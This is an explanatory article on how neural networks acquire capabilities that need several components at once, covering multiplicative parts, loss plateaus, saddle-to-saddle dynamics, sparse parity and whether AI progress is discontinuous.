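# Gradual and sudden capability gains in AI training when several components must change together

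## What it means for a capability to need several parts at once

The AI systems behind today's chatbots acquire their abilities through training, a long series of small automatic adjustments to the numbers inside a program. Some abilities use parts of the program that are each helpful alone, while others need several parts to work together. For instance, to continue a repeated phrase, a language model has to find the phrase's earlier occurrence and copy what came after it, and a fault in either step spoils the result. A *component*, or part, is a piece of a model, or a separate skill, that an ability needs. A *multi-part capability* is an ability that works well only when all of its components are good enough at the same time.

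Suppose an ability needs parts A, B and C. Training might improve all three together in small steps, so that the measured ability grows gradually. Or the ability might be absent until all three parts are in place, and then appear suddenly. Both patterns occur. Much depends on *partial credit*, meaning whether improving some of the parts improves performance during training while the others are still poor. This also matters to people who forecast AI, some of whom expect one missing component to hold back the whole field until it is supplied, followed by rapid progress.

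### How training changes a network

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In a language model, the formula takes in text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The *loss* measures how wrong those probabilities are, and it falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

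Training lowers the loss by *gradient descent*. For every weight, the computer calculates how fast the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly. Together, these rates form the *gradient*. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on new text. For example, a network might have a single weight *w*, whose best value is 3, and a loss of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0, the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining distance. A task that depends on a single part like this starts to improve immediately.

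A capability that needs several parts can be hard to learn because the gradient measures each weight's effect with all the other weights held fixed. If part A helps only once part B is good, and B is still poor, the gradient for A is close to zero, however useful A would be later.

Most large language models are *transformers*, networks made of stacked layers that each contain several *attention heads*. An attention head scores every earlier token for relevance and copies information from the high-scoring ones to the current position. Even a single head has parts in the sense above, because one set of its weights determines where it reads and another determines what it copies, and the head is useless if it reads the right place but copies noise. A *circuit* is a set of such components that together perform one computation. The best-known example involves the induction head, which finds an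 earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

Chance also affects training. The weights start at random values, and the training text usually arrives in random order. A number called the *seed* determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seeds start with different weights and can end with different abilities. Researchers save copies of the network during training, called *checkpoints*, so they can later see when an ability appeared.

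### Added, multiplied and all-or-nothing parts

Each of the parts A, B and C has a quality between 0 and 1, where 0.1 is poor and 0.9 is good.

If the parts are added with equal weight, the ability score is the average of A, B and C. Improving A from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the score by 0.033 regardless of B and C, so improving any part raises the score from the first step of training.

If the parts are multiplied, the ability is A × B × C. When B and C are both poor, a given improvement in A raises the score from 0.001 to 0.002. When B and C are both good, the same improvement raises it from 0.081 to 0.162, a gain 81 times as large. Improving one part raises the score in proportion to the product of the others, so the same improvement adds much less early in training than it does later, when the other parts are better.

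In the *all-or-nothing* case, partial progress doesn't help at all. An example is parity, where a model sees a string of random bits, each 0 or 1, and must say whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each part is the ability to read one of the three bits. Suppose a model correctly reads a 1 and a 0 but cannot read the last bit. The answer is odd if that bit is 0 and even if it is 1. Both are equally likely, so the model is right half the time, the same as a model that reads none of the bits.

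| Parts in place | Added (average) | Multiplied (product) | All-or-nothing (accuracy on parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.009 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.081 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 100% |

On a graph, the last two columns would look much alike, flat at first and then rising, but they differ in how training can proceed. The product grows ninefold with each part, so there is a faint signal to follow all the way, whereas parity provides no such signal. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) proved that a predictor missing even one of the relevant bits can do no better than guess, and that the gradient, averaged over all possible data, does not push toward any incomplete set of those bits.

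How the parts combine also depends on how the model is scored. Language models usually train on the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the right token, and logarithms turn products into sums. If that probability were exactly A × B × C, the four rows of the table would give losses of 6.9, 4.7, 2.5 and 0.3, and each part would lower the loss by 2.2 regardless of order. On a test that counts right answers, the parts would multiply instead, and the same model, when sampled, would score about 8 percent with two parts and 73 percent with three, though real networks seldom factor this neatly.

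To test which case describes real language models, Dong switched off one part of a circuit at a time in Pythia, a family of openly published models with many saved checkpoints, for seven capabilities at three model sizes. In the median result, 17 percent of the capability remained. If two to six equal parts simply added together, 50 to 83 percent would have remained. Switching off a random head outside the circuit left 100 percent. This is good evidence against adding but weaker evidence for all-or-nothing, since a product also collapses when one factor goes to zero. Dong also counts a component as a part only if removing it destroys the capability, so some of the result follows from the definition. The test also concerns finished circuits. Dong accepts that real circuits form in stages, starting with parts that have uses of their own, and argues that partial credit is missing in the last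 step, when parts must change together.

### Sudden over steps, over sizes and over years

A gain can be sudden over the training steps of one run, over model sizes, or over calendar time for the field as a whole. Writers often mix these. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats abilities that appear only in larger models under the same heading as phases within a single training run. *Emergence* is the usual word for the appearance of an ability that was near zero in smaller or earlier models, and it covers both cases.

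Individual training runs give direct evidence of sudden gains. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. One task, continuing a repeated sequence, needed two kinds of attention head, one that reads the previous token and one that copies. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. When they put the attention patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, most of the ability appeared early. Putting in more heads raised the probability further, which suggests that an incomplete set of heads provides some of the ability. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000, so a climb lasting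 several hundred steps would also look like a sudden jump.

In the same experiment, the change across model sizes was more gradual. The jump came at quite different steps for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never made it. At 160 million and 410 million weights all ten did, and larger models did so earlier on average. This gradual shift can still look sudden if we compare only finished models. Suppose, with invented figures, that training stops at step 143,000, and that one model would need until step 150,000 to acquire an ability while a slightly larger one acquires it at step 140,000. The smaller model ends with none of the ability and the larger one with all of it, although the larger one needed only 7 percent fewer steps.

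The choice of random seed can create or hide a sudden jump in capability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on counting and addition with hundreds of seeds at each model size, then tested them on sequences longer than any in training. On the counting task, performance jumped sharply with size under one seed and rose almost in a straight line under another, with the same data and settings. A lab that trains one model per size sees only one such curve and can't tell how much of its shape is due to the seed. Addition also showed a real threshold. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, but they became the majority only at larger sizes.

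Release dates are an even less direct guide to how a capability developed, because the public sees only finished models. A system that improved smoothly over months of training still enters the record on a single day. Conversely, a large gain on one test can disappear in a broader measure. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent and its successor Claude Fable 5, released less than seven months later, scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Part of that gain was catching up, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already scored about 75 percent.

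The research group Epoch AI also combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the index when it was released in June 2026, and the trend line for leading models was at 162.0 on that date. Epoch included Fable 5 when fitting the line, which makes the gap a little smaller, but the index shows no jump like the one on the mathematics test.

### Steep rises and true breaks

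Growth can be very fast and still continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on AI forecasting, uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for growth like that of the world economy over ten thousand years. On a scale of millennia, the industrial revolution seems sudden, but the whole record fits a single accelerating trend. The usage comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued that AI would be another acceleration of this kind.

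The definition of a break in progress should not depend on how steep the graph looks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would suggest, and measures its size in years of past progress. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year when a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

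Because this measure subtracts the progress expected from the old trend, a learning curve can stay flat and then jump suddenly back to that trend without counting as discontinuous. For example, if nothing happens for a century and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts reports discontinuities, or breaks from an established trend, that equal at least ten years of progress, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that clearly broke a trend by more than a century's worth of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less clear. These counts are weak evidence of how common discontinuities are, because the group looked for technologies that people already suspected of having jumped.

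This measure gives modest numbers for AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It scored 136.6 on Epoch's index, up from the previous leader's 130.0 in June of that year. The leading score had risen by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to that June, so o1-mini made a little over two years of progress in about three months, a discontinuity of roughly two years. At Epoch's own fitted rate for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, the discontinuity would be just under one year. At 3 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would have required a score near 161, which the leading models reached only in April 2026.

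Two years may still be a lot in this field. AI Impacts set its thresholds for technologies with long records and slow trends, such as ships and cotton gins, whereas Epoch's series begins in 2023. The more lasting change was in the slope, which rose from 6 points a year to 14 when reasoning models arrived. The level jumped only slightly, but even a sudden change in rate is inconsistent with the smooth acceleration Christiano describes.

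AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. It excludes any metric that goes from zero to a positive number, because the first unit would equal infinitely many years. Many tests of a multi-part capability behave this way, staying at zero or at chance until the last part is in place. To measure or predict such a jump, one needs another quantity that was already changing, such as the quality of the separate parts.

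## How parts that multiply each other produce a plateau and then a sudden drop in loss

The simplest model of a multi-part capability consists of the parts and nothing else. Suppose an ability has *k* parts with qualities *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to *a*ₖ, the network outputs their product, and the right output is 1. The loss is half the squared error:

loss = ½(1 − *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₖ)²

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) arrives at this loss by studying *deep linear networks*, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Each layer supplies one part for every pattern the network has to learn. Depth adds no computational power, because a chain of matrix multiplications equals a single one. The learning curves still show long plateaus followed by fast drops, because the layers' weights multiply each other during training.

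### The push on each part

Gradient descent moves each part at a rate equal to

(1 − product of all the parts) × (product of the other parts).

The push that training gives each part is the remaining error times the product of the other parts, which measures how much changing that part currently changes the output. If four parts all start at 0.01, the error is almost 1, but the other three parts multiply to 0.000001, so the push on each part is about a millionth. If the other three were already at 1, it would be about 1. The push grows as the parts grow, and once every part has doubled to 0.02, it is eight times as strong.

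If the *k* parts start equal, they stay equal, so one equation describes them all. Their shared quality *a* grows at the rate *a*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *a*^*k*). The table gives the time until the product reaches one half. With a step size of 0.1, one unit of time is ten training steps.

| Number of parts | Time to reach 0.5, parts starting at 0.01 | Time to reach 0.5, parts starting at 0.1 | Time for the product to climb from 0.1 to 0.9 |
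|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 1.8 |

The last column barely changes, which means that adding parts greatly lengthens the wait but leaves the speed of the climb about the same. The drop looks sudden only because the same graph also shows the long wait. In the four-part case, after 4,950 of the 5,000 units, each part has reached 0.1, the product is 0.0001, and the loss has gone from 0.5000 to 0.4999. The loss curve still looks flat, although the product has grown ten-thousandfold.

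The more parts there are, the more a smaller starting value lengthens the wait. With two parts, the push is proportional to *a*, so *a* grows exponentially, and a start ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units of time to the wait. With three parts, a start ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times as long, and with four, about a hundred times as long.

A single part has no plateau, because the push on it equals the remaining error, which is largest at the start. The same is true of any part whose partners are finished. If three of the four parts are held at 1, the last one grows from 0.01 to one half in 0.7 units instead of 5,000. If two are held at 1, the product of the other two reaches one half in 4.6 units. Clamping experiments in transformers, described later, apply this test to real circuits.

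Learning can also start quickly when only one part is strong. Saxe and colleagues showed that with two parts, the difference between their squares stays constant during training. If one starts at 1 and the other at 0.01, the weak part initially grows at a rate of 0.99, and the product reaches one half in about 0.6 units of time. The parts end at roughly 1.27 and 0.79, whose product is 1.

### When more parts mean exponentially more steps

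In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) proved that when a model is a product of *k* single weights with ordinary random starting values, gradient descent almost always needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *k*, for a broad class of losses. Standard initialization gives each weight an average square of 1, but its average size is then below 1, so the product of many weights is usually tiny. For twenty weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, a typical product is about three millionths. The loss has no local minima that could trap training, so the delay comes entirely from the small gradients.

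Shamir also found plateaus in products that start near 1. In his example, seven weights begin close to 1, but the target product is −1. Training shrinks all the weights together, and as their product approaches zero, so do the updates to each weight. Progress then stalls until one weight happens to turn negative, after which the others grow again and the loss drops. Training can therefore create the small values that cause a plateau, even if the starting weights are large.

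Saxe and colleagues had already found a way for deep networks to avoid long delays, at least when the layers start aligned with each other. The delay depends mostly on how small the whole product is at the start. A hundred parts that each start at 0.912 have a product of about 0.0001, which takes about 85 units of time to reach one half, far less time than four parts that each start at 0.01 need. Deeper networks need smaller steps to stay stable, but with the best step size for each depth, the number of steps levels off as depth increases. Saxe and colleagues confirmed this with deep linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Delays still grew with depth when the layers started as ordinary random matrices, but not when they started as random orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it.

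### Parts that can point the wrong way

In a real network, a part is usually a vector or a matrix, and it can point in the wrong direction as well as being too weak. The simplest case is a table of numbers whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ, for two fixed lists of numbers *u* and *v*. Such a table has *rank* one, meaning that a single pair of lists generates all of it. The network has its own lists *x* and *y*, which start at random, and it predicts *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ. Under a squared-error loss, gradient descent moves *x* at the rate

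*u* × (overlap of *y* with *v*) − *x* × (squared length of *y*),

and it moves *y* by the mirror image of the same rule. The overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it is zero when the two lists have nothing in common.

The term with the minus sign shrinks *x* in every direction. The other term adds only the right direction, *u*, in proportion to how good *y* already is, so any component of *x* in a wrong direction decays. The component along *u* starts small. In a random list of 100 numbers, the component along a given direction is typically a tenth of the list's overall magnitude, and in a list of 10,000 it is a hundredth.

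These two effects give the loss curve three stages. If all four lists have length 1, the loss starts at about 1, half of it from failing to predict the target and half from the random guess itself. As the wrong components decay, the loss falls towards one half, which is what a network that always predicted zero would score. A visible early improvement can therefore come entirely from unlearning the random start. Meanwhile, the right components of *x* and *y* grow, each in proportion to the other, but the loss stays near one half until their product is large enough to affect it, and then drops to zero.

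The length of the plateau depends on the rank of the target table. A rank-ten table is the sum of ten rank-one tables, and a network can learn it with ten pairs of lists. In simulations with lists of 100 numbers, the plateau was longer at rank ten than at rank one. At rank 100, the maximum, there was no plateau, and the early decline led directly into a slow tail. This is because a hundred random lists of 100 numbers cover every direction. A single random list captures about a tenth of a given target direction, ten capture about a third, and a hundred capture all of it, so every target list has a strong signal from the first step. The network also learns different parts of the target at different times, which spreads out any remaining drop.

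This matters for transformers because attention heads are low-rank by design, meaning that each head works in a much narrower space than the one that carries information between layers. A toy version of a head has two matrices that determine where it reads and two that determine what it copies, and its loss is the squared distance from a target head. The training update to a reading matrix includes a factor for how well the copying matrices already agree with the target. At the start this factor is close to zero, and it can have the wrong sign, which moves the reading matrix away from the solution. In simulations, the loss stayed flat until the matrices came close enough for the signs to agree, and then dropped. Flipping the signs of two matrices together leaves the head unchanged, so there are many equivalent solutions and one is usually nearby. The toy omits the softmax, the step that turns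 a head's relevance scores into fractions that add up to 1, so it is only suggestive about real heads.

### From saddle to saddle

If all the parts in the product model are exactly zero, the gradient on each part is also zero, although raising all the parts together would lower the loss. This is a *saddle point*, a setting where the gradient is zero but some nearby settings have lower loss. The loss plateaus while training passes slowly near such a point. Training can also converge to the saddle point. For example, if one of two parts starts at 0.01 and the other at −0.01, their product has the wrong sign, so gradient descent shrinks both towards zero. If their sizes differ even slightly, training eventually escapes.

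A network usually has many patterns to learn, and training can pass a saddle for each. Saxe and colleagues split a linear network's task into *modes*, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern. The strength of the link is the mode's singular value. Under their assumptions, each mode follows its own S-curve and takes a time roughly inversely proportional to its strength. In a two-layer network, modes with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25 that all start at 0.0001 reach half their final values after about 4.6, 8.5 and 15.6 units of time. The loss therefore falls in steps, starting with the strongest mode.

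Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that this is the general pattern when the starting weights are very small. Training passes near a series of saddles, and the network implements a more complex function at each one than at the last. In one experiment, a four-layer network was trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 table of rank three, and its loss showed three plateaus. They proved only that training moves from the first saddle to the second, and for networks of more than three layers they proved this only with a probability of at least one half.

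Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended this account to convolutional and attention networks. If a network with two attention heads has reached the best solution two heads can express, then a three-head network with an inactive third head computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero. This point is usually a saddle, because activating the third head could lower the loss. They proved that such points exist in every architecture they considered, and that paths connect each one to a point with one more active unit. Whether training follows these paths is less certain, because their argument for that is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks, including an attention model without the softmax.

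In linear networks, units can be learned one at a time because the modes in the data differ in strength. If the weights start at 0.001 and the second mode is half as strong as the first, its weights have reached only about 0.03 when the first mode has been learned. If it is nine-tenths as strong, they have reached about 0.5, and the two drops in loss nearly merge.

In the attention model, chance differences in the starting weights make the heads form at different times. Each head's contribution behaves like a product of three parts, so the wait before it forms is roughly one divided by its starting value. In the product model, a head that starts at 0.010 is half-formed after 99 units of time, when one that starts at 0.009 has reached only about 0.08. Which head forms first would therefore depend on the random seed.

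### What determines the length of the first plateau

Theory published in 2026 carries these results into networks with nonlinear layers. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, considered networks of any depth in which the first *r* layers start at a small scale ε and the rest start at ordinary size. They proved that the time to leave the first saddle depends on *r* as follows:

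- With one small layer, it doesn't grow as ε shrinks.
- With two, it grows as log(1/ε).
- With three or more, it grows as 1/ε^(*r*−2).

These growth laws are the same as the product model's, with small layers in place of parts. At ε = 0.01, four small layers give a factor of 10,000, which is twice the 5,000-unit wait in the four-part model. The total number of layers affects only a constant multiplier, so the escape time of a fifty-layer network with two small layers should depend logarithmically on ε, as it does for a two-layer network. Rawal and DeWeese tested the law by fitting the multiplier at the smallest ε for each *r* from 1 to 6 and predicting the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched their simulations.

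The same paper describes an exception to the staircase. A network with a single output can learn several features of the target together as it leaves the saddle, in proportions fixed in advance by the data and the target. A plateau followed by one drop therefore doesn't show that the network learned only one feature.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. It shows that the fastest way out of the first saddle is biased towards low-rank weights in the deeper layers. In each of these layers, one direction in the weights dominates the others, and it dominates more strongly in deeper layers. This fits the idea that training adds one simple function at a time, though the result covers only the first escape.

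Attention adds its own delay. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses an attention model that starts from small weights and finds that the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, stay near their starting size throughout the first stage. This is because, to a first approximation, they receive no gradient near zero. Meanwhile, the model's other weight matrices grow and quickly settle into a rank-one form. So a head in this model can't learn where to attend until other parts of the network carry useful information.

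### What changes while the loss is flat

A network can learn a good deal while its loss stays flat. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) separated the learning of directions from the learning of strengths. In their model, the network's directions line up with those of the target early on, while its output is still close to zero and the loss hasn't moved. This phase takes about the same time however small the starting weights are. The strengths grow later, and they take longer to grow when the starting weights are smaller.

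Their formula gives the time at which the network learns each mode. Let ρ measure the squared size of the starting weights. At time *s* × log(1/ρ), the network has learned every mode stronger than 1/(2*s*). With ρ = 10⁻⁸, the logarithm is about 18.4, so the network has learned the modes stronger than 0.5 after 18.4 units of time and those stronger than 0.25 after 36.8. With a few well-separated strengths, the loss again falls in a staircase. With very many modes of closely spaced strengths, the steps merge and the loss declines smoothly, although each mode still follows a sharp S-curve.

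These results assume that the network computes its gradient on all the data at once. Real training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to every step. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found little sign that this noise helps a network leave its plateau. In their experiments, noisy training learned the modes in the same order as noise-free training, and usually more slowly. Their formula partly explains this result. The random fluctuations in a mode shrink along with the mode, so they are weakest on the plateau, where they would be most useful.

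The fluctuations in a mode peak before the network has fully learned it. If the training labels contain no errors, the peak comes when the mode reaches half its final strength in a two-layer network and 60 percent in a four-layer one. The drop in loss is well under way by then, so the peak is a good marker of when learning happens but gives little advance warning.

### How far real training meets the assumptions

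Most of these results need small starting weights. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of the starting weights to *w*^(−γ), where *w* is the width of the layers and γ is a number the experimenter chooses. When γ is below 1, a wide network starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, and the loss falls exponentially with no plateau. At γ = 1, the plateau's length doesn't change as the network gets wider. Above 1, it lengthens with width. A wide network can avoid the plateau because it adds up a huge number of products, and if the weights aren't too small, their many small contributions add up to a large one.

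The usual recipes for initializing a network keep its output at an ordinary size, which in this scheme falls in the range without a plateau. The Maximal Update recipe, which is designed to keep very wide networks learning new features, corresponds to γ = 1. So plateaus from small weights aren't inevitable in large models, and their length depends on developers' choices.

A product can also start small when the weights are not small. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies wide two-layer nonlinear networks, with starting weights of ordinary size, trained to imitate a fixed target network of the same shape. At the start, each neuron overlaps very little with any target neuron because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. The neurons first collectively fit a rough approximation of the target, without any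 one of them resembling a particular target neuron. Much later, individual neurons begin to match individual target neurons, and the loss drops again. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this delay grows at least roughly as the cube of the width.

The exact formulas of Saxe and colleagues also assume that the layers start aligned, so that the output directions of one layer are the input directions of the next. Random weights don't satisfy this assumption, but it is partly justified because a two-layer linear network with small weights becomes aligned by itself early in training, an effect called silent alignment. In simulations, the learning curves of a three-layer linear network that started from small random weights came close to the predicted S-curves, and so did those of a network with nonlinear neurons on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably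 depends on the task. Corlouer and colleagues likewise found that their qualitative results held in networks whose layers weren't properly aligned.

Language models train on the logarithmic loss described earlier, which removes the plateau only if the logarithm acts directly on the product of the parts. If the probability of the right token were that product, the push on each part would be 1/*a*, so the weakest parts would improve fastest and there would be no plateau. But inside a transformer, the parts usually multiply to produce a score, which a further step converts into a probability. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and the score for the right one is the product of four parts. The push on each part is then the product of the other three times the probability of the wrong token, which is about one half at first. The wait from 0.01 is about 10,000 units, twice as long as before.

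In simulations of the rank-two version of the toy matrix model, this loss produced two plateaus instead of one. At full rank, there was still no plateau.

The training algorithm also affects how long the plateau lasts. Most language models train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so a tiny but steady push becomes a step of normal size. In the product model without noise, this nearly eliminates the wait. With a step size of 0.001, four parts get from 0.01 to the halfway point in about 830 steps, whereas plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs about 50,000. In a large network, however, a weight's gradient mostly reflects other tasks and batch noise, so Adam would divide by the size of that larger total, and a push of one millionth would stay negligible. Simulations of the matrix toy are consistent with this,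 since Adam kept the S-curve at low rank but brought back a plateau at rank 100. Each simulation used only a few random starts, so they are weak evidence about how often this happens.

Transformers also differ from the product model because each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network, so a layer that does nothing useful yet doesn't block the others. Multiplication happens within particular components, such as the reading and copying weights of one head, and between heads in different layers when one uses the other's output. A fifty-layer transformer is therefore not a product of fifty parts. The number of parts that must improve together may be quite small, and the waits in the table are modest for two or three parts.

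Finally, the escape law of Rawal and DeWeese requires a signal at the start, and every escape time it gives is inversely proportional to that signal's strength. They measure the signal by multiplying each input by its correct output and averaging over the data. If the average is zero, the law gives no finite escape time, however large the starting weights are. Parity is one such task, since no single bit is correlated with the answer.

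## Tasks that give no signal until every part is right

Neural networks can learn parity, the all-or-nothing example from the opening section, even though it lacks the starting signal that the escape-time formulas need. In the general version, *sparse parity*, each string has *n* random bits, and the answer is "odd" if an odd number of *k* particular bits are 1. The learner has to work out which *k* bits matter from many strings and their answers.

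With three hidden bits, the possibilities are:

| First hidden bit | Second hidden bit | Answer if the third is 0 | Answer if the third is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even | odd |
| 0 | 1 | odd | even |
| 1 | 0 | odd | even |
| 1 | 1 | even | odd |

Each row has one "even" and one "odd", so knowing the first two hidden bits doesn't make either answer more likely. The same is true of any other pair.

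A nearly correct guess doesn't help either. Write a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1, so that the parity is the product of the hidden bits. Suppose the hidden bits are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and a learner guesses *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₄. Multiplying the parity of the guessed bits by the true parity gives *x*₃*x*₄, because any bit times itself is 1, and *x*₃*x*₄ averages zero over random strings. A guess with two positions right therefore does no better than a guess with none. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, noting that correlations can't be used to tell which guessed positions are correct unless the whole set is.

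### How large the search is

With 50 bits there are 1,225 possible pairs of hidden positions, 19,600 triples and about 2.1 million sets of five. Picking out the right set takes little data, and the difficulty is in the computation. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 20 examples an average of only 0.02 wrong triples remain.

Theorists measure that difficulty with *statistical queries*. *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (2017) describes the model as one where the learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the average of some function of an example and its answer, which it receives to within a tolerance τ. At a constant tolerance, finding *k* hidden bits among *n* takes on the order of *n*ᵏ queries.

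One average can test only a limited number of sets. If a function takes values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. At a tolerance of τ = 0.1, a query rules out at most 100 triples, so 19,600 triples need about 196 queries. At a tolerance of 0.01, one query could test up to 10,000 triples, but estimating an average that precisely takes about 10,000 examples instead of 100, so the total work stays about the same.

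Gradient descent mostly fits this model. A gradient is an average over examples, and the tolerance represents the error from sampling a limited batch, as *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) explains. The model fits only loosely when training uses one example at a time, and networks with specially designed architectures can imitate other algorithms.

One of those algorithms, Gaussian elimination, solves parity easily. It is the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations. If all the answers are correct, each example is an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a little over 50 examples are usually enough to determine the hidden set. The lower bound doesn't apply because the method combines whole examples instead of taking averages. The method fails if a small share of the answers are wrong, and Barak and colleagues report a widely held conjecture that every algorithm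 then needs a number of steps that grows like *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. Several encryption schemes rely on that conjecture.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Barak and colleagues found that, on small problems, ordinary gradient descent comes close to the lower bound. They tried inputs of *n* = 10, 20 and 30 bits with *k* = 2 to 4 hidden bits, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, and 15 main network designs. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached 100 percent accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. It grew faster on larger problems, so the evidence for near-optimal training covers only small ones.

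Most of the runs had a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. It would be natural to think that the network wanders at random until it happens on the right set, but several findings count against this:

- A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. Across a million runs, none succeeded near the start.
- A random search speeds up in proportion to the number of searchers. Networks with up to three million neurons didn't speed up this way, and their training times levelled off.
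- Runs with the same starting weights but different training examples finished at similar times, so the start largely determined the wait.

Training finds the hidden bits by following a small gradient signal that favours them. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs and is active when the sum is positive. Apart from its sign, the gradient on the neuron's weight for bit *i* is the average of answer × *x*ᵢ over the examples that activate it. If bit *i* is one of the *k* hidden bits, multiplying the answer by *x*ᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. If bit *i* is irrelevant, multiplying gives a product of *k* + 1 bits. Whether the neuron is active depends slightly on every bit, so it correlates slightly with both products, but more strongly with the shorter one.

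For a neuron with equal weights on 51 bits, four of them hidden, the gradient is about 0.00115 on each hidden bit and 0.00007 on each of the others. With a batch of 32 examples, the sampling noise is about 0.12, roughly a hundred times the gradient on a hidden bit. But that gradient has the same sign at every step, while the noise partly cancels. If the gradient kept its starting value, its accumulated effect would exceed the accumulated noise after about 12,000 steps.

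This is consistent with incomplete sets doing no better than guessing. The neuron already responds weakly to all 51 bits, so the gradient on one hidden bit reflects its combination with the other three. Similarly, in the product model, the push on one part is the product of the others. Barak and colleagues made the link exact with an idealized network that outputs a product of *k* sums, each over its own block of bits. They proved that with three or more hidden bits and a long input, this network spends almost all of its training time with an error of at least 49 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

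They also plotted individual weights during training. The weights on the right bits grew steadily while the loss stayed flat, and the loss fell only once those weights were larger than all the irrelevant weights. They call this *hidden progress*. The plateau depends on the network. In very wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the *k*-th power, the error fell from the beginning.

Even when a downhill path exists, it can be extremely flat. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies models shaped like a binary tree on the parity of all *n* bits. No bad local minima block learning, and a downhill path leads away even from a half-learned solution. But the loss along any such path is flat to at least order *n*/2. With 50 bits, a move of size 0.1 would change the loss by roughly 10⁻²⁵, too little for any practical batch to detect.

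Larger batches shorten the plateau, but training still needs many examples. Barak and colleagues' proof for two-layer networks uses a batch so large, on the order of *n*ᵏ examples, that the right positions stand out after a single step. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the total number of examples from about *n*^(*k*+1) to about *n*^(*k*−1), a factor of 2,500 for 50 bits. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, because each example supplies *n* numbers to each neuron. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores very small entries, which makes it similar to Adam. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, but each step needs a huge batch. The network is also built for the task, since its neurons raise their input to the power *k*.

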